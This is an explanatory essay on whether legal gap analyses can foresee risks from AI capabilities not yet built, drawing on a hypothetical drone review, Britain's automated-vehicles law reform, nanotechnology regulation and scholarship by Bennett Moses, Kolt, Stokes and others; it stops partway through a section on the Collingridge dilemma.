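# Can legal gap analyses anticipate risks from AI capabilities that do not yet exist?

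## What a legal gap analysis is and how one is done

A legal gap analysis compares existing law with a technology's uses and hazards and lists what the law fails to cover. Lawyers, officials or academics usually carry one out for a government deciding whether a new technology needs new law. A hazard is a possible harmful outcome, and risk combines the severity of that outcome with its probability. A gap is a hazard that no rule addresses, or that a rule addresses with the wrong test, threshold or responsible person. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher on AI governance, uses a looser definition in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, where a regulatory gap opens when a technology develops beyond a law's ability to govern some behaviour.

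Legal gap analysis is older than the debate about AI. Frater, Stokes and colleagues (2006), for instance, applied it to nanomaterials for the British government in *An Overview of the Framework of Current Regulation*. Governments now apply it to AI, whose abilities change from year to year. This raises the question of whether it can identify hazards from systems that nobody has built yet, or only harms that are already known.

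Australia relies on the method most openly. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended that ministers complete the AI gap analyses already under way, begin the missing ones immediately, and turn to AI-specific law only as a last resort (*Harnessing data and digital technology*, 2025). That advice would delay any economy-wide statute like the European Union's AI Act until the reviews are finished, though the government did announce an AI safety regulator in November 2026 after a breach of a Medicare website (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). India unveiled its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Their action plan puts a regulatory gap analysis in the short term, amendments in the medium term, and new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" in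 the long term (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2026). India has since set up a group to coordinate AI policy, but it does not include the sectoral regulators (IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). The British government relies on existing statutes and regulators, but a spokesperson conceded in September 2026 that these may not always be enough as capabilities develop (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, rather than the government, ran the review, spending a year on whether existing law protects human rights against AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated bill and a new regulator.

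### The usual steps

Legal gap analysis has no standard procedure. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, warned in their *Submission to the Productivity Commission* that authoritative bodies differ on what it involves. Still, most reviews follow roughly the same five steps.

Reviewers begin by listing what people do with the technology. Frater and colleagues, for instance, made a table of applications ranging from sunscreen to rocket fuel. The Productivity Commission wants reviewers to cover how people use AI now or are likely to use it "in the near future", and then to ask whether each use raises the risk of serious harm above what it would be without AI. For example, fraudsters telephoned pensioners before anyone could clone a voice, so the analysis should count only the extra fraud that cloning makes possible.

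The next step is to list the laws that might apply, and advice differs on how broad that list should be. The Commission expects the reviews, taken together, to cover most areas of civil and criminal law, and would split the work among the agencies and regulators that already know each field. Davis and colleagues think that reading the whole body of law is too big a task and unnecessary. They would start from the areas of greatest risk and ask how current law deals with those. Their approach is quicker, but it requires ranking the risks before the legal work begins, so a hazard ranked low at that point gets no legal review.

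Then the reviewers ask the same questions of every law on the list. Much of this work is finding the trigger, the fact that makes a legal duty apply, such as a weight, a listed substance, an intended use or a person's intent. There is a gap if the new technology can cause the harm without meeting the trigger. The Cardiff team filled in a template for each regulation, recording how it provides for identifying, assessing and managing a risk. The Productivity Commission also asks which parties can influence the outcome, and how automation might displace legislation aimed at workers or operators, since a duty on the operator has little effect when there is no operator.

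The answers go into a table with one row per law or group of laws, so a reader can see whether the same fault recurs across fields. A fault that appears in every field may have little to do with the new technology and may instead reflect a weakness the law already had.

The last step is to recommend repairs. The Commission firmly prefers improving the guidance on an existing rule, or its enforcement, to changing the rule, and prefers changing it to writing a new one. A new rule should be technology-neutral, meaning that it targets a harm regardless of the means. For example, it would ban discriminating against job applicants, not just discriminating against them with software. The Commission offers as a template a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Because the legal part of that review covered a single statute, readers could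 trace each finding to the legal instrument that needed attention. However, many of the findings were only that more review was necessary. The Commission wants future reviewers to name the specific harm that each change would address and to say who should do any further work.

### A worked example: small drones

Suppose a country wrote its aviation rules in 1960, when nearly every aircraft had a pilot aboard. In 2010, shops start selling small drones, and the transport ministry orders a gap analysis.

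The reviewers list the uses they can see: aerial photography, crop inspection and racing. The hazards they list are that a drone might fall on a crowd or hit an airliner coming in to land. Four rules look relevant, and the reviewers test each against a typical drone of 2 kilograms.

| Rule of 1960 | Trigger | Result for a 2 kg drone | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot aboard an aircraft may fly it lower than 150 metres over a town | A pilot aboard | The rule does not apply, so anyone may fly a drone over a crowd | Extend the rule to aircraft under remote control |
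| The owner of any flying machine over 70 kg must have it inspected every year | Weight | The rule covers flying machines of every sort, but the drone is far below the threshold | Lower the threshold, or replace weight with a better measure of danger |
| The commander, meaning the person in charge on board, must keep a lookout and report collisions | Any flight | The rule applies, but nobody is on board to carry out the duty | Give the duty to someone on the ground |
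| Nobody may recklessly endanger an aircraft in flight, by whatever means | Reckless conduct | The rule works as it stands | None |

The low-flying rule fails on scope because it does not cover the drone, so changing the rule's numbers will not help.

The inspection rule has the right scope but the wrong threshold. A threshold can fail because its number is wrong or, as here, because it measures the wrong quantity. The drafters chose weight because, in 1960, it was a fair proxy for the damage a falling machine could do. That damage depends more closely on kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 2-kilogram drone at 20 metres per second carries ½ × 2 × 20² = 400 joules, and so does a half-kilogram drone at 40 metres per second. If the ministry only lowers the threshold to 1 kilogram, inspectors will check the heavier drone but not the lighter one, though either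 would hit a bystander with the same energy.

The lookout rule's scope and threshold are fine, but the responsible person is missing. The ministry could make the hobbyist holding the controls, the owner, or the manufacturer responsible. The Productivity Commission's question about who can influence the outcome can help it choose. The hobbyist can see the sky, but only the manufacturer can build in a device that keeps the drone away from airports.

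The fourth row is worth including even though it records no gap. A prosecutor could use the endangerment offence from the first day drones went on sale, because its drafters specified the harm but not the means of causing it. The offence applies only after somebody has behaved recklessly, though, so it doesn't cover a careful owner whose drone is badly made.

### Four kinds of legal problem

Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, gave the field its standard classification in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She argues that technology causes legal problems when it makes new conduct possible. An electric can opener saves time and needs no legislation, but railways, in vitro fertilisation and computers let people do things that earlier lawmakers had no reason to consider. She sorts the resulting problems into four kinds.

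Sometimes no suitable rule exists and somebody has to write one. Railways, for example, physically endangered workers and the towns along the line, and concentrated economic power. Nobody would have wanted a law for vehicles on fixed track before such vehicles were possible, but once they ran, the existing law of roads and carriages was not enough.

In other cases a rule exists, but lawyers cannot tell how it applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic parent, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" was clear except in cases of adoption. Afterwards, one woman could bear a child who was genetically another's, and both could claim to be the mother. American judges had similar trouble with frozen embryos. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over theirs, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, the appeal court gave the couple joint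 control, and the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property.

Bennett Moses's third group covers rules whose meaning is clear enough but whose scope is too broad or too narrow. She calls this a problem of targeting. The rule that common carriers normally had to deliver goods to the recipient's own premises was too broad, because it made sense for a man with a cart but was absurd for a railway. American disability law, as the Supreme Court read it when she wrote, was too narrow. It protected people with a present impairment, and so might not help a healthy worker whose employer had learned of a genetic risk. Courts can sometimes fix such a rule themselves. The rule that let firms put business records in evidence required the original entry, but a computer that constantly updates its files keeps no original, so many judges altered the rule to admit printouts.

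Finally, a rule can go out of date. People may switch from the conduct it governs to something else. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for copying on digital tape, but copying then moved to the internet, which the Act did not cover. The reason for a rule may also disappear. A California law of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent, which made sense when nobody could test paternity. Courts were hearing evidence from blood tests by the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980. A rule can also become too expensive to enforce, as when drivers buy radar detectors to escape speed traps.

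Different kinds of gap call for different repairs. If the 1960 lookout rule had said "the person in charge" without "on board", the hobbyist in the field might well have counted as the commander. A court ruling or official guidance could have settled that uncertainty. With "on board" in the text, only an amendment can close the gap. The classification also shows that a law-by-law search is weakest where no rule exists. A lawyer can find uncertain, badly targeted and outdated rules by reading existing law, but a missing rule leaves nothing to read, so the reviewer has to start from the hazard.

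Gutierrez used an adapted version of the scheme for AI. He sampled the academic literature and found fifty existing or future gaps in American law. Uncertainty accounted for 42 per cent, targeting for 26 per cent and obsolescence for 20 per cent, and only 12 per cent called for something new. One of his examples for Brookings is the Defense Department's 2012 definition of autonomous weapons. Scholars and officials have disagreed ever since about whether any weapon in the American inventory meets it. In Colorado, a drunk passenger in a fully self-driving car might be held responsible, as the driver, for a fatal crash. California's discount for safe drivers, which dates from 1988, serves no purpose if the owner never drives. The Food and Drug Administration's usual clinical trial is poorly suited to a diagnostic program that keeps learning after approval. The share of new problems may be small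 partly because the percentages describe what academics had written about, and a scholar who works from statutes is more likely to write about a rule that fits badly than about a harm that no statute mentions.

### Three things a review could be asked to foresee

Anticipating "future risk" can mean several tasks, some much harder than others. A capability is what a technology can do, whether or not anyone yet uses it that way. The 2010 drone review could have covered three kinds of future risk.

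The review could have looked for a new use of an existing capability. A drone that carries a camera can carry a packet of drugs over a prison wall without modification. Every fact the reviewers needed was available in 2010, so if their table omits prisons, it is because nobody thought to consult a prison governor.

It could also have considered a stronger version of the same capability, such as drones that fly for six hours instead of twenty minutes, or that lift 50 kilograms. This requires less imagination from the reviewers, who can vary the drone's performance around each threshold in the law and see where the rule stops working, without knowing when such drones will arrive.

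A new kind of capability is harder to anticipate. Suppose that drones one day choose their own routes and divide a job among themselves, with nobody at the controls. If the ministry repaired the lookout rule by giving the duty to the person holding the controls, the repaired rule would fail as the 1960 rule did, because there would again be no such person. Bennett Moses draws a parallel with traffic law, whose drafters limited how fast people may drive because cars can go fast, but didn't limit how high because cars stay on the ground. Until somebody described a flying car, a lawyer could read the whole traffic code and find nothing wrong with it.

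A stronger version of a capability can be hard to tell from a new kind, since enough extra performance may change what people can do with a machine. A workable test is to look at what triggers the legal rule. If changing a number in the trigger would make the rule work again, the capability is a stronger version of the old one. If the trigger depends on something that is no longer there, such as a pilot or an operator, the capability is of a new kind. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam letters has found a new use for it, while a chatbot that writes more convincing letters is a stronger version. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, is at least a candidate for a new kind, because many legal duties depend on what a person did or intended.

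### How to score a past review

Some years after a review, anyone can compare it with events by sorting each hazard into one of four categories. A hazard is a hit if the reviewers named it and it occurred, a miss if it occurred but they did not name it, an exclusion if they set it aside as out of scope, and a false alarm if they named it and it has not occurred.

Suppose the drone reviewers of 2010 warned of collisions with aircraft, and the first collision happened in 2014. That warning is a hit. They also warned that drones would bring down power lines and black out cities, but no such blackout has occurred. They didn't mention prisons, where smugglers began using drones in 2013, so that is a miss. Drones carrying explosives are an exclusion, because the ministry had told the reviewers to leave military matters alone. A miss means the reviewers had a poor method or bad luck, whereas an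 exclusion may mean only that their instructions were narrow.

A hit counts for more when the lead time is longer. Lead time is the time between reviewers naming a gap and the hazard appearing, which here is four years. If collisions had already been happening in 2010, the lead time would be zero, and the reviewers would deserve credit only for observation. The warning must also be specific enough for somebody to draft a rule from it, because a vague warning such as "Drones may endanger the public" would count as a hit for almost any harm that drones caused.

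Scoring a review also requires checking whether legislators closed the gap before harm occurred. If they rewrote the lookout rule in 2016, the reviewers had given four years' notice and legislators still acted two years late. That delay is the legislature's failure and doesn't lower the review's score. If legislators had instead acted in 2012 and no collision had followed, the warning would look like a false alarm, even though it may have prevented a collision. A warning should therefore be recorded as a false alarm only provisionally, and only after checking whether anyone acted on it.

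## The case that gaps can be found without a forecast

The drone reviewers of 2010 could have found the fault in the lookout rule without predicting anything, since any careful reader could have asked what would happen if nobody was on board. This suggests that gaps in general are properties of the legal text, so a reviewer can find one now even if the machine that exposes it is twenty years away.

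### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a rule applies to an event depends on the rule's wording and on the facts of the event.
2. The wording shows which facts the drafters took for granted, such as that every car has a driver.
3. A reader can suppose that one of those facts is false and work out the legal result, without knowing when or how it will become false.
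4. If the result is that a hazard escapes the rule, the rule has a gap, and has it already.

It follows that reviewers can find gaps for machines that nobody has built.

The first premise is ordinary legal reasoning, and lawyers do what the third describes whenever they argue from a hypothetical case. The second is plausible for many triggers. Officials who set weight thresholds for chemicals were thinking of bulk materials, and the drafters of many criminal offences were thinking of a human with intent.

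Regulation 104 of Britain's Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 forbids anyone to drive from a position where they lack proper control of the vehicle or a full view of the road. In *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered how this would apply to a car that drives itself. They concluded that the regulation restricts the driver if there is one but does not require a car to have one, so if nobody is driving, nobody commits the offence. They could work this out without knowing how the car's sensors would work or when it would go on sale.

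These findings are less informative than a forecast, though, because each has the form "if this fact stops being true, that rule stops working", with no probability attached. A ministry with two hundred such findings would still have to judge which facts are likely to change soon, and so which rules to repair first.

### Technology-neutral law

If gaps come from facts that drafters took for granted, drafters can avoid some of them by assuming less. Technology-neutral rules are appealing for this reason. Australia's National AI Plan relies on such rules in privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, and drops the mandatory guardrails that the government had earlier proposed for high-risk AI. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan as a nuanced approach "premised on a regulatory gap-analysis", citing the complexity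 and diversity of AI's applications. Her argument concerns variety rather than foresight, but it also supports relying on existing rules, because a statute on AI would have to suit both a medical scanner and a recruitment program, while existing law already deals with medicine and employment separately.

Gutierrez was even more confident about American law. Writing for Brookings, he found few if any cases in which AI would require an overhaul of government, and he thought officials could adapt existing policies to close even the gaps he classed as new. But he added that future applications "may tell a different story".

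Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, told IDM that using the Australian plan to govern AI agents was like regulating drones with road rules, because some parts apply but most of the risks fly straight past. Her comparison could also support the view that gaps can be found without a forecast, since anyone who reads the road rules with drones in mind can see what they miss, although that reader must already have thought of drones.

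### Driving law without a driver

The best evidence for this view comes from Britain. The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked the country's two Law Commissions, independent bodies that recommend law reform, to review the law for vehicles that could drive themselves. The review began in March 2018 and was the first time either Commission had to adapt the law to circumstances that mostly "do not yet exist".

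Under their terms of reference, the Commissions were asked to identify gaps or uncertainties in the law on driverless cars. The issues were who counts as the driver or responsible person, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility when a person and a system share control, whether interference with the cars calls for new offences, and how to protect other road users. The Commissions were not asked to decide whether driverless cars were desirable.

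The Law Commissions concentrated on drivers, because British traffic law places most of its duties on them. They analysed 69 offences that a driver can commit and looked for four kinds of problem. First, a few offences might block safe vehicles. Regulation 107, for example, forbids leaving a car on the road with its engine running unless a licensed person attends it, and an empty driverless car could hardly comply. Second, many other offences, such as speeding, arise from steering, braking and accelerating, and someone else would have to be responsible for them when the system was in control. Third, drivers have duties unconnected with steering, such as arranging insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts, and someone else would have to take these on. Fourth, a car might need a human to take over when it left the motorway or met sudden fog, and there was no legal term for a person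 who was not driving but had to be fit to drive.

The Commissions also did not have to guess which kind of driverless car would succeed. Carmakers were gradually adding automation to cars that could go anywhere, while technology companies were developing vehicles that needed no driver but worked only in certain places. The Commissions decided to treat the two approaches equally, and their eventual scheme covered both.

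The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommended three new legal roles after three rounds of consultation, more than 350 meetings and 404 written responses. The user-in-charge is the person in the driving seat while the car drives itself. Prosecutors could not charge this person if the car ran a red light, but they would still have to arrange insurance, stay awake and take over after a clear warning. The authorised self-driving entity is the manufacturer or developer that puts the car forward for approval, and a regulator would hold it responsible if the car ran the light. If a vehicle needs nobody in the driving seat, a licensed operator would oversee the journey and everyone aboard would be a passenger.

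### What Parliament adopted, and what is in force

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the Act implements the review, which made 75 recommendations. The Act includes all three roles. Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while an authorised feature is engaged. The definition does not depend on any particular sensor or software, so it should still apply if the technology changes.

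The Act also closes gaps outside the driving offences. The review had found that the law on corporate manslaughter, fraud and health and safety did not fully cover companies that misled the regulator about safety, so the Department for Transport lists new offences of misrepresentation and non-disclosure. The Act also extends older offences of tampering with a vehicle and supplying defective parts to software, and makes it a crime to market a car as self-driving without authorisation. Ministers added a power the Commissions had not recommended, to require local authorities to publish traffic orders digitally.

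The Law Commissions declined to choose a number for how safe the cars must be, calling the choice essentially political. Respondents had suggested anything from 5 to 75 per cent safer than human drivers. Parliament decided that the cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and left the details to a statement of safety principles.

Much of the scheme is not yet operating. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the main provisions on permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, along with the power over digital traffic orders. The permits originated in the review's second consultation, in which the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart concluded that driverless services would not fit the law on taxis, private hire cars or buses. But London's first paid robotaxi rides, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched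 on 3 September 2026, did not use the permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars run under the old private hire rules, so a licensed driver sits in each one and remains legally responsible. At that point, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit.

Ministers cannot authorise any car as self-driving under the Act until the safety principles take effect, and the consultation on them closed only on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Until the principles take effect, officials assess vehicles under a 2018 statute. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

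Even so, the lead time is good. The Commissions published their first analysis almost eight years before those London rides, which still had human drivers. Several American and Chinese cities already have fully driverless services, and Britain legislated for the capability before it reached British streets. Whether the new roles will work in practice is unknown.

### How far the case carries over

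The Commissions did not know when driverless cars would arrive, but they had a detailed description of them. The Society of Automotive Engineers had already divided automation into six levels, from none to full, and the government was putting £250 million into research and development projects, which industry matched. Under the trigger test, a driverless car is a new kind of capability. The review handled it well, which supports the view that gaps can be found without a forecast. But the reviewers knew from the start that the law could no longer assume every car had a human driver.

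The Commissions also consulted, and consultees drew their attention to research showing that people are bad at passively watching a machine work. This was one reason they wanted a sharp line between cars that need watching and cars that do not. Reading the traffic offences would not have revealed this problem, or what a driver does in a cab besides driving. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that the vehicles on trial could not take wheelchairs, and that operators planned to run them without a driver to help older or disabled passengers. The committee heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. The Act requires permit holders to report on safeguarding and on the needs of older and disabled people, so these problems are not misses. The committee also heard from private hire drivers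 who were desperately worried about their livelihoods. Employment law was outside the Commissions' remit, so their concern is an exclusion.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) tries to apply the British scheme to AI agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy, with liability resting largely on the user at the lowest level and shifting towards developers as the user loses control. It treats the British law as a similar graded scale, which is not quite right, since the Commissions recommended a single threshold and did not tie it to the engineers' levels. The brief concedes that cars are physical and have a narrower scope than agents. The difference in scope matters for gap analysis because the Commissions could list the duties attached to driving, whereas an agent might do both bookkeeping and travel booking, so the equivalent list would cover much of the statute book. Agents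 such as OpenAI's Operator were already in use when the brief came out, so it too dealt with a capability that had already been named.

For a capability that nobody has described, the argument depends entirely on the second premise, that the wording shows what the drafters took for granted. Sometimes it does, as with "driver", a word that a clerk could find by searching the text. But drafters and judges seldom write down what they have never thought to doubt, so a rule can be technology-neutral only about differences that somebody has considered. In *R v MacDonagh*, an English case of the 1970s, a disqualified driver had pushed his car along the road with one hand on the steering wheel. The court held that this was not driving. Lord Widgery said that the essence of driving was using the driver's controls to direct the movement, "however that movement is produced". His definition is neutral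 about the engine because the case had made him think about movement without one, but it still has a person at the controls.

A reviewer could try to find gaps without a forecast by varying every background fact that a body of law rests on. Suppose there are 40 such facts and the reviewer has listed them all. Testing each alone takes 40 checks, but some faults appear only when two facts fail together, and 40 facts make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs. Regulation 107 has a fault of this kind. The Law Commissions thought that a car with nobody inside might still comply if a licensed person attends it from a remote control centre, so the conflict arises only when the car is empty and nobody is controlling it from elsewhere. Checking 780 pairs is laborious but possible. Listing the facts is harder, because the list will omit any fact that nobody has thought to question.

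The English Commission's own record shows how easily that happens. In May 2014 it published *Taxi and Private Hire Services*, a full review of the law on hired cars. The review dealt with online booking and with shared and on-demand rides, which were changing the trade at the time, but it still assumed that a vehicle has a separate, human driver, as the two Commissions later acknowledged. The review was not about automation, so this may be closer to an exclusion than an oversight. Fourteen months later the government set up its centre for driverless vehicles, and by 2019 the same Commission was proposing a separate licensing regime for cars without drivers.

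## The case that the method favours present harms

Critics of legal gap analysis think that omissions like the taxi review's are typical. They argue that the method has a present-harm bias, meaning that reviewers miss future harms more often than harms that already occur. If reviewers overlooked harms at random, they would miss both kinds about equally often.

### Five places where the present enters

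Reviewers who list current uses can test the law only against those uses. In 2009 nanotechnology mostly meant products like sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. Andrew Maynard, a specialist in the safety of nanomaterials, wrote in *Living in a post chemistry world* (2020 Science, 2009) that most people, though not all, thought existing rules could just about stretch to cover many such products. The materials in them were passive, meaning their properties typically stay the same whatever happens around them. He expected more trouble from active materials, such as particles that change what they do in response to a laser pulse or a shift in acidity. A review of the products on sale in 2009 would have missed the hazards of that later generation.

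A defender of the method can reply that reviewers could list trends as well as products. Maynard thought scientists probably knew enough about where the field was heading to do this. He cited Vrishali Subramanian and colleagues, who had used the research literature from 1995 to 2008 to define five types of active nanostructure. A reviewer could test a chemicals law against each type without knowing which products companies would sell.

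Rare harms are harder to demonstrate when reviewers require data about hazards. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. After ten years, reviewers will have records of about 1,000 deaths from the first technology. For the second, there is about a 99 per cent chance that they will have no deaths on record, and for a machine that nobody has built, they are certain to have none.

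But reviewers can also use data about how harm happens. As Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, new technologies often do damage in familiar ways, such as through fumes or toxic waste: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Such data helps less when the harm has a new mechanism, and people disagree about how much evidence legislators should demand in that case.

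If each regulator reviews its own field, as the Productivity Commission recommends, a hazard spread over many fields may also look minor in each one. Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, discusses AI tools that write code and sometimes introduce security flaws. Most of the harm falls on people who use the finished software but have never used the tool. If banks, hospitals and power stations all run such software, three regulators will each see a small problem with a supplier, and none will be responsible for the tool.

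On the other hand, each regulator knows its own statutes, and many gaps lie within one field. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that AI mostly changes activities that already fall under traditional jurisdictions, though he mentions specific gaps, such as maritime law's long-standing definition of a ship as a "manned" vessel. A maritime lawyer would be most likely to notice that gap. For hazards that cross fields, a coordinator could compare the regulators' tables.

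Relying on experts can also keep a review focused on present systems, because experts know best the systems they have worked with. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, to produce English text, and it turned out to write computer code as well. Kolt adds that people observe only the abilities they test for, so even a well-chosen panel may not know what an existing model can do. Reviewers can consult more widely, as the Law Commissions did, and Kolt recommends that regulators test leading models, require disclosure from developers and protect whistleblowers. These measures gather knowledge that somebody already has, so they cannot produce a warning about an ability that nobody has yet noticed.

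The last source of bias is the unit that a law regulates, such as a product, a substance or a model. This may be the hardest to remove, because reviewers take the unit from the statute they are reading. Maynard observed that most rules on substances depend on what a material is made of, not on what it does. A lump of iron and a knife have much the same composition but pose different dangers, and the same can be true of structures too small to see. A review based on such units therefore misses hazards that come from how something behaves, or from many units acting together. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise the product-based design of the European Union's AI Act on similar grounds.

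A defender can answer that the wrong unit is a wrong trigger, like the 70-kilogram threshold in the drone example, and so belongs in the table as a gap. Some drafters have already chosen a different unit, as in medicines law, which depends partly on what a product does. But finding the right unit takes thought. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, asks whether nanotechnology regulators are trying to govern a material's composition, its properties or its function. He suspects function, in which case "nano" may not be a useful legal category.

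### Stokes on inherited regulation

Elen Stokes, a co-author of the 2006 Cardiff review of nanomaterials, later argued that a new technology placed under old rules inherits their assumptions as well as their badly fitting thresholds. In *Nanotechnology and the products of inherited regulation*, Stokes (2012) wrote that policymakers usually deal with a new technology by deferring to an existing regime, whose assumptions are hard to scrutinise because they are so old and deeply ingrained. In Europe, products containing nanomaterials inherited consumer protection rules and, with them, a predisposition towards opening up the internal market. Stokes thought that ad hoc amendments could not escape that focus.

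If she is right, reviewers could fill in every row of their table correctly and still miss concerns outside the regime's purpose. They ask whether a rule covers a hazard, but not usually whether that purpose suits the new technology. This is partly a disagreement about values. A preference for open markets would affect the treatment of both present and future harms, and would favour present ones only if it also limited the evidence that officials collect.

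*Innovation Types and Regulation* (Smismans and Stokes, 2017) describes a case in which finding no need for new law made officials less likely to find one later. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that existing legislation covered the risks of nanomaterials "to a large extent". Since 2003 the Commission had been assessing the economic, social and environmental effects of all new legislation and major policies. Because it proposed no new law on nanomaterials, it did not have to make such an assessment, and it made only one, for medical devices. Most of the evidence came instead from scientific work under the existing rules, such as opinions on titanium dioxide and carbon black in cosmetics.

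Smismans and Stokes call this "deliberate regulatory ignorance". They note that the Commission treated nanotechnology as a modest technical advance when discussing risk, but as a radical one when discussing economic growth. The word "deliberate" may be unfair, because officials could have sincerely believed the risks were familiar. They would also have learned more from broader assessments about costs and public attitudes than about the toxicity of future particles. But the effect on the evidence would be the same whatever their motive.

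Bosso's survey of nearly 90 papers on nanotechnology and governance supports the same point. He concludes that American rules then about forty years old shape how policymakers define the risks of new materials, and that fundamental reform is unlikely without a perceived crisis. But he expects most health and environmental problems from nanotechnology to be variations on old themes, so that "we know which questions we need to ask". On that view, inherited rules are a reasonable guide only to familiar hazards.

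### Kolt on rare, large-scale harms

Kolt, who teaches law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is concerned with improbable but enormous harms. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argues that AI creates such risks because new abilities can appear suddenly. In one case, researchers merely trained a model for longer, and it went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly.

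He gives several reasons why such risks get little attention. People, including lawmakers, tend to overlook improbable events, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever they cannot quantify. Developers have little incentive to make up for this, because they are racing their competitors and would bear only a fraction of the harm from a disaster.

Kolt found that the main American and European proposals, as they stood in 2023, were weak on three groups of hazard: failures of general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task and are built into many products; malicious use as the technology spreads; and gradual damage to social and political institutions. As an example of malicious use, he cited a drug-discovery model that people adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. The draft EU Act exempted systems developed for scientific research,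 although a research model can be just as dangerous if misused.

The third gap shows most clearly how a legal definition can exclude a hazard. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. If an AI system changed the result of an election by nudging the opinions of a million voters, the definition would not cover the damage, because none of them would have been injured or lost money. Kolt blames the influence of product safety law, which he calls "fundamentally individualistic".

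He proposes that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harm, rely on several strategies that are unlikely to fail together, choose strategies they can scale up, keep testing new ones, and give worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis. Under the last of these five principles, a regulator choosing between the two technologies in the earlier example would deal first with the one that might kill 100,000 people at once, even though both have the same expected death toll.

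Kolt's article is evidence against the view that gap analysis cannot look ahead, because it is itself a gap analysis. He compared proposed laws with hazards and listed what the laws would miss. He could see large future harms because he started from the hazards instead of the statutes. But his lead time on general-purpose systems was short, since ChatGPT was already in wide use and European lawmakers were arguing about how to regulate such systems.

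### Liu, Maas and colleagues on disruption of the whole system

Another group of legal scholars, Liu, Maas and colleagues, object in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* to studying AI one area of law at a time. Their example is deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography, and bans in California and China followed. The debate had concentrated on fake pornography and fake videos of politicians. It paid less attention to fake text, which might prove more useful for propaganda, and to the subtler danger that if people stop trusting recordings in general, a politician caught on camera can dismiss genuine footage as fake.

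Liu and colleagues give five reasons why work of this kind goes wrong:

1. Attention follows publicity and shocking incidents, which are a poor guide to how serious a problem is.
2. Lawyers treat symptoms separately in each field, although the cause may be the same. Autonomous weapons and driverless cars, for instance, both raise the question of who is liable for a machine's decision.
3. Without a common framework, nobody can easily tell a superficial problem from a structural one.
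4. Immediate questions within one sector, such as liability for an accident, crowd out indirect effects.
5. A one-off solution presumes that technology and society will stand still. Early deepfake detectors looked for faces that did not blink, and within months forgers had made faces that did.

They add a sixth reason specific to AI. Law ordinarily sorts things into agents and objects, and AI does not fit neatly into either group. Existing law could therefore cover everything humans do and still have gaps for AI.

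As a remedy, they propose a general model of how technology disrupts law, which starts from the new things that people can do. Liu and Maas (2021), in *Solving for X?*, similarly distinguish between solving problems that are already defined and finding new ones, and they regard the first as necessary but insufficient. An ordinary gap analysis mostly solves defined problems, because the hazards are listed before the legal work begins.

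The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued against this kind of criticism in 1996, when he mocked the idea of a separate law of cyberspace by comparing it to a "law of the horse". He thought lawyers would learn more from general rules than from collecting every case that involved a horse. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied that studying the internet revealed something general, that software design can control behaviour much as law does. Liu and colleagues side with Lessig, but they acknowledge a further objection, that law often adapts gradually to new technology. They reply that this adaptation may deal with the direct problems while nobody watches the indirect ones.

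The deepfake bans were legislatures' quick reactions to a new scandal, so they do not quite prove that gap analysis favours present harms. A slower review that covered fraud, elections and the law of evidence together might well have identified the risks of fake text and the loss of trust in genuine recordings.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of a review

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

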